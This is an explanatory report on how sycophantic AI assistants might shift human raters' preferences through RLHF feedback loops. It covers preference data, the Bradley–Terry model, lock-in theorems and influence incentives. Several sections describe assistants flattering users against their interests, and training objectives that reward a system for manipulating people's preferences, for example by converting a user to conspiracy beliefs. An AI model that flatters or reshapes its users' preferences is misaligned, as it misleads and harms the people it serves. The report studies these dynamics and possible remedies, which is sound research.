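# How agreeable AI assistants may change the preferences of the people who rate them

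## How ratings train assistants, and how assistants could change the raters

People's ratings partly shape how AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude behave. People compare or grade an assistant's answers, and its developer trains the next version to produce more of what they liked. Since people tend to like agreement, this training can push assistants towards flattery. After long use of an agreeable assistant, people may also rate disagreement lower than they used to, and their ratings may then make later assistants even more agreeable. Whether this loop exists depends partly on how ratings are used in training.

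### Where the ratings come from

A *rater* is anyone whose judgment of an answer is used in training, from a paid annotator to a user who clicks a thumbs-up. The records of these judgments are called *preference data*.

Ratings traditionally come from paid workers, who read a request and two answers to it, then pick the better answer. Their instructions differ considerably between projects. For HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, according to Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. For a later dataset, Community Alignment, 3,603 people in five countries were paid 28 to 90 dollars an hour to give their own opinions, with no outside rubric, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports. Costs vary too. *Skywork-Reward-V2*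 (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers, at a cost of 10 to 70 cents a pair. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical commercial vendor contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and treats a contract of about half a million dollars as small.

Ratings also come from public voting sites such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads two answers, usually from different models, and votes. The votes feed a public leaderboard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. So a lab may have reason to please Arena's voters even if it doesn't train on their votes.

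Ordinary users also give ratings inside the product, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or when ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers side by side. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but nothing obliges them to choose carefully, and a company cannot slip test questions into their conversations as it can with paid staff. Lambert notes that some applications use these clicks in training and others use them only to compare versions. That difference matters a lot for the claim about a loop, because heavy users are the people an assistant has had the most chance to change.

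### From ratings to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already follow requests. The developer collects data on which of its answers people prefer and uses the data to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict, as a single number, how highly people would rate an answer to a given request. The developer then trains the first model, the assistant, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

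The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score $s_A$ and answer B has score $s_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. This matters when we ask how a rater has changed.

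In the last stage, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal result given by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Because the reward is in the exponent, a modest lead in score can become a large lead in how often the assistant gives that answer.

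Developers collect new ratings as their models change. According to Lambert, preference data work best when they concern answers from the current family of models, and Meta collected data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Because collection is repeated, raters whose preferences have changed can influence later models. But developers now also train on automatic checks of correctness and on comparisons that other AI models make. Lambert reports that academic work finds these synthetic comparisons perform about as well as human ones, while frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

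### When agreement is a fault

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction or doubt. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 discussion by Cotra, in which sycophants "want to do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Later researchers narrowed it to behavior they could measure, such as a model repeating a user's false belief.

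Agreement alone is a poor sign of sycophancy, since users are often right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false and the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. This excludes cases where the model agrees out of ignorance, but it also limits the test to questions with a known answer, and much of what people ask assistants about has none. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a student who writes that one failed exam has ruined their whole future. An assistant that agrees has endorsed a bad inference, even though there is no known answer to check it against.

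*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that can handle such cases. A response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Under this rule, a kind tone is not sycophancy, and neither is a change of mind in response to good evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues draw a similar line by labelling the user's claim before they judge the response. Their labels allow for claims of faith or value and for private experiences that no outsider can check.

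The same distinction applies to raters. *Agreement bias* is the extra credit a rater gives an answer for agreeing with the user, compared with an equally good answer that doesn't. A rater who picks the agreeing answer because the user was right doesn't show this bias. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that data full of users who were right can teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly, so that it also agrees with users who are wrong.

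### The four links

The whole claim needs four things to be true.

1. Raters favour agreement beyond what its quality earns.
2. Training on their ratings amplifies that bias in the assistant.
3. Using the resulting assistant changes people, so that they favour agreement more.
4. The changed people's ratings enter the training of later assistants.

Links 1 and 2 don't require raters to change. Even if every rater always gave agreement the same small bonus, stronger optimisation could make an assistant more sycophantic, and Shapira and colleagues prove when it does. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even with fixed raters, a model repeatedly retrained on comparisons of its own answers can oscillate or collapse onto a narrow set of answers. So if successive assistants became more flattering, that would not prove that their users had changed.

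Links 3 and 4 distinguish this claim from the ordinary account of sycophancy. According to Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), most earlier models of repeated retraining on human choices treat people's preferences as fixed. Their own model, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, lets exposure change those preferences. The direction of the change is uncertain. Du and colleagues suggest that long exposure may accustom users to affirmation, but also that mechanical or exaggerated praise may tire users and drive them away. Their account is theoretical and includes no new data. If users do tire of such praise, experienced users would rate flattery lower than newcomers do, which would slow the shift toward more flattering assistants.

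Link 4 can fail even if link 3 holds. People might come to want more agreement but never rate a response, or a developer might train on ratings from carefully instructed specialists instead. The change would still matter for the people themselves, but it would not feed back into the assistants.

### A worked example

Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. The candid answer points out the flaw, and the agreeable answer praises the plan. If raters judged only quality, they would rate the candid answer 1.0 higher, and 73% would choose it.

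If raters give the agreeable answer a bonus of 0.5 for agreeing with them, the candid answer's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Despite this bias, 62% of raters still correctly prefer the candid answer.

If months with an agreeable assistant then raise the bonus to 1.2, the candid answer trails by 0.2 and only 45% of raters prefer it. The majority label flips even though both answers are unchanged.

Training can magnify the difference. In a simple example, the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, the reward model fits the ratings exactly, and the optimisation strength is 5 (an arbitrary value). Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the trained assistant gives the candid answer 92% of the time with the earlier raters and 27% of the time with the later raters. The 17-point drop among the raters therefore leads to a 65-point drop in the assistant.

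Older data reduce the effect of a change in raters' preferences. If half the comparisons date from before the change, about 54% of the pooled comparisons favor the candid answer, and the trained assistant gives that answer 67% of the time. How far the feedback loop can go therefore depends on both how much assistants have changed people and how much of the training data comes from those people.

### Four changes that look alike

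A developer who saw the candid share fall from 62% to 45% could not tell why from the labels, because at least four different changes would produce the same fall.

The first possibility, and the simplest form of the preference shift, is that people have come to enjoy agreement more for its own sake. This change would probably last after people stop using the assistant, and it might also affect how they take advice from friends and colleagues.

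People might instead have changed their standard of comparison. Someone used to constant warmth may hear an ordinary correction as cold. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this would change pairwise choices only if the candid answer's score fell by more than the agreeable one's, in this case by 0.7 more. If both scores fell equally, thumbs-up rates would drop but pairwise choices would stay the same. The change in standard might well fade after a few weeks with a plainer assistant.

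A third explanation is that raters' beliefs about what assistants are for have changed. A person who has begun to use an assistant as a confidant may mark criticism down as bad service but still want plenty of it from an editor. If asked to rate the same two answers as an editor's comments, this person might return to their earlier ranking. Beliefs about the rating task can also affect ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes using training and interface design to bring people's stated preferences closer to the model of preference that an algorithm assumes. If interface design can change stated preferences in this way, redesigning a rating screen might change them unintentionally.

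The share of raters who choose the candid answer can also fall because the mix of raters changes, even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose some users give agreement no bonus, so 73% of them choose the candid answer, and the rest give it a bonus of 1.5, so 38% do. If the users with no bonus make up 69% of raters, the overall share is 62%. If enough of them grow bored with flattery and leave that they make up only 21%, the share drops to 45%.

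More ratings of the same kind would not show which of these it was. Cai and Li consider a related case in which a user chooses between answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A fully attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time if its answer is better 60% of the time. A mostly careless user can also pick it 60% of the time when its answer is always better. No number of such labels can distinguish the two users without outside knowledge.

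A history of each rater would help, but preference data rarely include one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the data often include timestamps, but don't reliably identify raters and usually lack records of what each rater saw earlier. They also hypothesize, but have not tested, that stressful working conditions shift what paid raters reward, which would be another rival explanation for any drift among those raters. They would take drift seriously only if it persisted after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes in the rating instructions.

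The remedy depends heavily on why the ratings changed, although the next reward model is trained on the same labels whatever the cause. If the mix of raters has changed, a developer can reweight them or recruit the missing ones. If raters' beliefs have changed, the developer can address this with clearer instructions. If their standards have changed, they might need time away from the assistant or fixed examples to judge against. A change in taste is harder to remedy, because the ratings then accurately reflect what people now want.

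### What evidence could show about each link

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters favour agreement | Audits of preference datasets; experiments lasting one session | How much extra credit agreement earns at equal quality | Whether earlier use of assistants caused the bias |
| Training amplifies the bias | Proofs; tests of a model before and after training | Whether a given bias in the labels grows in the assistant | Whether the labels will change later |
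| Use changes people | Experiments that assign people at random to agreeable or candid assistants for weeks | Whether exposure causes a change in ratings of the same answers | Whether developers train on these people's ratings |
| Changed ratings enter training | Developers' records of whose ratings they used, and when | Whether the route from user to later model is open | How much the ratings had changed |

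It is easy to infer too much from experiments that last one session. If a person gives a flattering answer five stars, that shows they like flattery, which is relevant to link 1. To test link 3, the experiment would have to show that the flattery changed how the person rated something else afterwards. Longer experiments can be skewed by people dropping out. If critical users abandon the agreeable assistant faster than others do, the mix of people rating it will change despite the random assignment.

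Studies of recommender systems and professional raters offer less direct evidence. Recommender systems, which choose videos or products and learn from clicks, have had a version of this loop for longer than assistants have. Studies of them can show that a system shifts the ratings it learns from, though clicking on a video differs from judging advice. Studies of examiners and other professional raters can show that standards drift with time and repetition. Lambert still lists as an open question whether repeated labelling shifts labellers' preferences. A mathematical model can show what would follow if all four links held with given strengths, but someone has to measure those strengths.

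## Mathematical models of a model and its raters changing together

In the business-plan example, a change in the raters produced a larger change in the assistant, but the example stopped after one round of training. Modeling further rounds requires one equation for how ratings change the assistant and another for how the assistant changes the raters. Shapira and colleagues model how ratings change the assistant when raters' preferences stay fixed. Wei and colleagues add the assistant's effect on the raters. Comparing the two models shows which results depend on raters changing.

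### When raters stay the same

Shapira and colleagues consider requests in which a user reveals a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. Some answers endorse the belief and others correct it. A comparison between one answer of each kind is a *mixed pair*. Only mixed pairs can train a reward model to score agreement itself higher or lower than correction.

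Their measure of rater bias takes every mixed pair, finds the probability $P$ that raters prefer the agreeing answer, converts it to log-odds and averages:

$$B = \text{average over mixed pairs of } \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores. If that model describes the raters correctly and there are plenty of data, $B$ equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. In the business-plan example, which has only one pair, $B$ was −0.5 for the earlier raters and +0.2 for the later ones.

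Because $B$ averages log-odds, it can give a different result from a simple count of wins. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. They then win 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, because the tenth pair's log-odds are negative and large enough to outweigh the other nine. An auditor who looked only at the win rate would conclude that these raters were biased towards agreement, but the reward model fitted to them would, on average, score agreement slightly lower.

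The next step is what training does with that reward model. Write $A = 1$ for an answer that agrees and $A = 0$ for one that corrects, $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of agreement by exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r}}$$

where both the covariance and the average run over answers from the starting model. Agreement rises if agreeing answers are over-represented among the answers with large values of $e^{\beta r}$, and falls if they are under-represented. When optimisation is weak, this reduces to comparing average rewards, so the sign of $B$ settles the direction.

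Under stronger optimisation the best-scoring answers dominate, which can reverse the effect on agreement. With the same raters and a starting model that agrees half the time, weak optimisation makes the model agree slightly less often, since $B$ is negative. At $\beta = 1$ it agrees 57% of the time, because it has learned to avoid grotesque flattery and produce more of the mild kind, which scores slightly higher than corrections. Stronger optimisation can also reduce agreement where weak optimisation increased it, if a few corrections score exceptionally well.

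The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model agrees with a share $p$ of false beliefs, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$. If the model gives the same answer whatever the user believes, training has almost no agreement to amplify.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with a user's mistaken guess attached and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They scored these with three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then drew several answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, which were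 the majority. The reward models may have been responding partly to style, since the instructions that produced agreeing answers also made their tone more encouraging.

### Who wrote the question

$B$ could be positive because a rater finds the agreeing answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or because the rater holds the same mistaken belief and picks the answer that matches it. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, since that person certainly holds the belief the request reveals. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such "author-coupled" labelling produces more sycophantic reward models than labelling by strangers. They don't test this, but a simple test would have the writer of each request and someone else rate the same answers.

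If the conjecture is right, it matters for the loop, because votes on Arena and thumbs-up clicks inside a product are author-coupled by design. A developer that moved from paid annotators to user feedback might see the ratings favour agreement more, and could mistake this for a change in people's preferences.

### A correction that leaves the raters alone

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a fixed penalty from every agreeing answer:

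$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. For the raters above, at $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.30, which lowers agreement from 57% back to 50%. Of all the policies that avoid an increase in agreement, the penalized one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should lose the least in other qualities.

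The penalty only restores the starting rate, so a model that already agreed too much will continue to do so. It also needs a detector that can recognise agreement and identify false beliefs. Training against an imperfect detector can teach the assistant to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. Shapira and colleagues have not trained an assistant with their version of the penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a cruder one reduced sycophancy.

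### What fixed raters don't explain

Ratings aren't the only source of the behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families, from the raw pretrained model to the released assistant. Every pretrained model shifted its answer towards a claim placed in the question, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent before post-training but present in every version after it. Two of those later versions had been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but no preference training, so this habit doesn't come from preference training alone either.

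Raters also do not reward agreement equally in every case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that the sign and size of the pressure toward agreement in real preference data depend on whether the user's claim is valid, on the subject and on how the raters were instructed. A single $B$ for a whole dataset would average over these differences.

A feedback loop can also arise when people's underlying preferences stay fixed. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies such a case, in which a developer keeps refitting the reward model while training the assistant against it. The assistant's answers determine what the next reward model learns from, and if training ignores that influence, the two models can settle in a misaligned state.

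### Letting the raters move

Wei and colleagues represent each answer as a list of features and a population of raters as a list of weights $w$ on those features. An answer's reward $r$ is high when its features align with the weights. Each round of their model has three steps.

First, raters see $K$ answers from the current assistant and choose one. The probability of choosing answer $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{\tau r_k}}{e^{\tau r_1} + \dots + e^{\tau r_K}}$$

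where $\tau$ sets how sharply choices follow rewards. With two answers and $\tau = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Second, the developer retrains the assistant on the chosen answers, mixed with *reference data*, which here means a fixed collection that doesn't depend on the current assistant or its raters. An answer's share of the next assistant's output is then

$$\eta \times H \times \text{its current share} \;+\; (1-\eta) \times \text{its share of the reference data}$$

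The factor $H$ is above 1 for answers that raters choose more often than their share would suggest and below 1 for the rest. The chosen answers make up a fraction $\eta$ of the training data, so $\eta = 1$ means there is no reference data.

Third, the raters' weights move towards the average features of what the new assistant produces:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

From here on, $\beta$ is the *adaptation rate* instead of the strength of optimisation. It is the fraction of the distance to the latest assistant that people's preferences move in one round. Preferences never change when $\beta = 0$ and fully match the latest assistant's when $\beta = 1$.

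Unlike RLHF, this scheme has no reward model, because the assistant learns directly from the chosen answers. But as $K$ grows, each round multiplies an answer's share by $e^{\tau r}$ and rescales, which is the formula for ideal RLHF with $\tau$ as the strength of optimisation. The more important difference is that each round starts from the previous round's assistant, so the effects of successive rounds multiply.

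Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the system can settle into a state where the assistant gives only one answer and people's preferences match that answer exactly. Such a state exists for every possible answer. They also prove in their lock-in theorem that if the assistant and the raters both start close enough to one of these states, the system moves into it, and the share of all other answers shrinks geometrically.

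The theorem covers only systems that start very close to lock-in. For two answers with $K = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, its conditions require one answer to already make up more than 95% of the output, with preferences nearly aligned to it. For systems that start further away, whether they lock in has to be worked out case by case.

### A two-answer illustration

The following case uses the equations of Wei and colleagues, but the numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any measurement. An assistant can give an agreeable answer or a candid one. Let $p$ be the share of agreeable answers and $d$ the raters' preference for them, so that a negative $d$ means raters prefer candour. With $K = 2$ and no reference data, the equations become

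$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,\sigma(\tau d), \qquad d' = (1-\beta)\,d + \beta\,(2p'-1)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the primes mark the next round. The first equation says that an agreeable answer gets into the training data either because both answers shown were agreeable or because one was and the rater chose it.

In one example, $\tau = 1$ and the assistant starts out agreeable 70% of the time, perhaps because of its earlier training, while its raters start with a mild preference for candour ($d = -0.1$).

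| Round | Agreeable share, raters fixed ($\beta = 0$) | Agreeable share, raters drifting ($\beta = 0.2$) | Drifting raters' preference $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | −0.004 |
| 2 | 68% | 69% | +0.07 |
| 5 | 65% | 73% | +0.25 |
| 10 | 59% | 87% | +0.52 |
| 15 | 53% | 98% | +0.78 |

In the first round, the assistant receives the same feedback in both cases and becomes slightly more candid. But the drifting raters spend that round with an assistant that is agreeable more than two-thirds of the time, and their preference for candour almost disappears. By the second round they prefer agreement. After that, their ratings make the assistant more agreeable, which in turn strengthens their preference for agreement.

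When raters' preferences stay fixed, the candid answers they prefer slowly win. Candid answers become the majority in round 18, and after 100 rounds the agreeable share is under 2%. In this case, the main effect of drift is that agreeable answers win instead, and they also win faster.

A stronger initial taste for candour doesn't necessarily prevent the reversal. If the raters start at $d = -0.5$, so that 62% of them pick the candid answer from a mixed pair (as the earlier raters of the business plan did), agreement still wins, but if they start at $d = -0.55$, candour wins. The outcome also depends on how quickly people adapt. With the original start of $d = -0.1$, agreement wins at $\beta = 0.02$ and candour wins at $\beta = 0.005$. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for assistants. Its value would also depend on how long a round lasts, because people have more time to change between yearly retrainings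 than between weekly ones.

These equations don't inherently favour agreement. If the assistant had started out candid 70% of the time, with raters who mildly preferred agreement, the same process would have led to candour. The equations lead to flattery only when the starting point is already flattering enough, and something outside them has to produce that starting point, such as the fixed-rater bias that Shapira and colleagues analyse.

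The case above also assumes that each new assistant is built on the last. A developer could instead restart every round from the same base model. We can model this by combining the drift rule with the RLHF formula, using a base model that gives both answers equally often and an optimisation strength of 5, as in the business-plan example. If raters have a fixed preference of 0.1 for agreement, the agreeable share stays at 62% in every round because nothing accumulates. If their preference drifts at $\beta = 0.2$, the share climbs to 99%, because the change in raters' preferences still compounds even though the assistant is restarted.

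### How reference data steady the loop

With enough reference data, Wei and colleagues prove, there is only one resting point, and the system reaches it from any start. The proof shows that each round brings any two possible states of the system closer together, so all histories end in the same place. The condition is

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

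$L_p$ limits how much one round of selection can magnify a difference between two assistants, and $L_w$ does the same for a difference between two sets of raters. If people's preferences never changed, $\eta L_p < 1$ would be enough, so the extra term accounts for drift in those preferences.

The condition is a worst-case bound that is sufficient but far from necessary. At $\tau = 1$ it requires more than 99.7% of the training data to be reference data, which leaves ratings almost no role and makes the bound useless to a developer. In the two-answer case, with reference data split evenly between agreeable and candid answers, the exact threshold is 20%. Above that, the agreeable share returns to half from any starting point. With 10% reference data, the run in the table would still shift towards agreement, but the agreeable share would level off at about 87%.

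Even when the system has only one stable outcome, that outcome can be bad. If the reference data are 70% agreeable and make up half of the training data, the two-answer system settles at about 75% agreeable regardless of where it started. Old preference data are an obvious source of reference data, but any bias in them affects where the system settles.

Reference data also provide a simpler guarantee. Under the retraining equation, an answer's share of the assistant's output is at least its share of the reference data multiplied by the reference data's share of all training data. If reference data make up 30% of the training data and contain only candid answers, at least 30% of the assistant's answers stay candid, however the raters change. This assumes that the assistant reproduces its training mix exactly.

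Wei and colleagues use this idea to reduce the cost of reference data. The developer names the kinds of output to protect, sets a minimum share for each and lists what each kind costs to collect. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the cheapest mix. In their image experiment, they aimed to keep each of four expensive categories at 8% of output or more. When an even mix of reference images made up half of the training data, all four were below 8% and the images cost 41,000 units. Raising the even mix to 80% of the data met the target but cost 65,600. The mix found by linear programming met it for 44,043 and made up only a third of the data.

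### The image and text experiments

The main experiments of Wei and colleagues used a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, a formula simulating human raters selected 5,000, and the generator trained on the selected images. When the simulated raters initially preferred aeroplanes and no real photographs were mixed into the training data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the raters initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten categories stayed close to equal whichever preference the raters started with.

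The text experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to write news items in four categories. With simulated raters who preferred sport, more than 90% of the output was sport by round 10. The theory fitted less well here. GPT-2 didn't write an even mix of news even when trained entirely on one, and a reference set designed to keep world news at 15% of the output kept it at 14%.

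These runs confirm that selection compounds under imperfect training and that reference data slow or stop it. They provide much less evidence about drift. The simulated raters wanted the winning category from the start, and in the main runs their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the output each round, so the lock-in came from almost fixed preferences. When Wei and colleagues raised the adaptation rate to 30%, lock-in slowed, because the raters first drifted towards the still-varied output and wanted aeroplanes less. None of the reported runs shows the pattern in the table, where drift overturns the raters' original preferences. The runs also involved no human raters and no outputs that agreed or disagreed with anyone.

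### Drifting towards what one is shown, or tiring of it

The reversal depends on the third step, in which people come to like what they see more of. Wei and colleagues support this step with studies in which AI writing tools changed people's text or opinions. Both are real effects of exposure, but neither is a change in how people rate answers.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same equation as this rule to model an older idea from psychology, the *mere-exposure effect*, which is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment it describes, people rated the proportions of invented products, and each extra showing raised the rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03. Much of the research on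 this effect uses meaningless material, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, which is quite different from an assistant's correction of someone's business plan.

Curmei and colleagues also describe findings that point the other way. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. Viewers' happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three short viewings. This is habituation, and *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) builds it into a model of recommendation in which enjoyment depends on earlier exposures and the time between them. Long experiments with users could test whether people come to like an assistant's agreement more over months, as with a familiar shape, or less, as with an overplayed song.

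The consequences for the loop are easy to work out. Keep everything in the two-answer case the same, but let exposure push people away from what they have been shown:

$$d' = (1-\beta)\,d - \beta\,(2p'-1)$$

From the same start, with $\beta = 0.2$, the raters' preference for candour rises from 0.1 to 0.16 in the first round. The agreeable share drops below half by round 10, reaches a low of about 46% around round 15 as people begin to tire of candour too, and then settles at half. Lock-in does not occur, even without reference data. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) makes the same general point about recommender systems, where boredom creates a negative feedback loop.

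Raters who tire of agreement won't necessarily end up with a candid assistant. If they also have a lasting taste for agreement, the agreeable share settles where their boredom exactly offsets that taste. Adding a lasting taste of 0.4 to the equation above, as the term $+\,0.4\beta$, gives a resting point of 70% agreeable. Unlike under drift, the share stays there. If flattery levels off after several generations with no change in method, a developer has some reason to suspect habituation.

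A third possibility is that people return to their own baseline whatever an assistant shows them, which Curmei and colleagues call hedonic adaptation. If this were the only effect, the long-run outcome would resemble the fixed-rater case, and candour would prevail if the baseline favours it. They also argue that a model in which people end up consuming one kind of content almost all the time is unlikely to match real behaviour, which is a general reason to doubt complete lock-in.

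Dean and Morgenstern analyse another rule, *biased assimilation*, in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. They prove that repeated exposure to one item strengthens a person's initial reaction to it but never reverses it. Under this rule, raters who mildly preferred candour would like flattery less each time they saw it, so the reversal in the table couldn't happen. Raters who began with a mild taste for flattery would come to like it more.

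A mixed population would then split, which a single average preference can't represent. Wei and colleagues define a version of their model with several groups of users but leave the analysis of its behaviour for later work. They also discuss other ways people might respond, including adapting more slowly as the gap grows, but in all of them people still move towards what they are shown and never tire of it. If users did split, the direction in which the assistant changed would depend on which group supplied more of the ratings.

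## Whether training rewards a system for changing its users

The raters in the two-answer illustration came to prefer agreement as a side effect of exposure, even though the training rule gave no credit for changing them. An *influence incentive* exists when the training objective itself rewards changing people, so that a system trained well enough would learn to do it.

When a change in raters' preferences is only a side effect of training, its direction depends on how the assistant behaves, so a mostly candid assistant would have pushed the same raters towards candour. But if training rewards the assistant for changing preferences, that incentive pushes raters towards whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. A preference for flattery is a plausible candidate, because praising a business plan takes less skill than finding its flaw.

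Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, and *hidden* if the training method would not discover the behaviour even with ample data and computing power. A small change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. They also note that removing an incentive to change people is different from rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, since such a reward would discourage changes of mind that come from good evidence.

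### A decision process with changing preferences

Reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, but human preferences constantly drift, as Lambert notes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions to allow for this. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

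- a set of states $s$ of the outside world;
- a set of cognitive states $\theta$ of the person, covering preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgment;
- a set of actions $a$ open to the system;
- a rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ that gives the chance of each next state of the world and the person;
- a reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ for each cognitive state.

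The standard model has only one reward function, but here the same event can earn different scores depending on which version of the person judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every version. Someone then has to decide which version's judgment counts.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values each step of inaction at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who values further conspiracy theories at 100 and inaction at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his original state.

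Suppose training maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given according to his preferences at the time.

| Steps counted | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

Once training counts three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Before his conversion, Bob would have objected to this, even on behalf of his later self. Bob reacts the same way in every row, so the incentive comes entirely from the *horizon*, the number of steps counted.

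Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without it, making the change is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the system loses reward only while changing the person and keeps benefiting afterward.

The same arithmetic applies to an assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery is rated 0.5 points lower than candour for each of the first ten answers, while the user gets used to it, and 0.2 points higher for each answer after that. Recovering the initial loss of 5 points takes 25 more answers, so training rewards changing the user only if it adds up ratings over more than 35 answers.

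A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. A system that counts only the next click favours clickbait, but clickbait leaves users disillusioned, so a system that also counts later clicks may not favour it. Similarly, long-horizon training would discourage flattery if people tire of it. The risk from a long horizon therefore depends on whether people tire of agreement or come to expect it.

Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive more broadly than it is defined here. They say an objective creates one if every optimal policy makes people's preferences evolve differently than if the system had done nothing, even when the change is a side effect. Bob's case also meets the narrower definition, because his conversion is what raises the total.

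### How a long horizon enters training

The most direct way to reward an assistant for changing its users is to train it on the total reward from a whole conversation or a series of sessions. An early answer then gets credit for everything the user does later, including any generous ratings the answer led the user to give.

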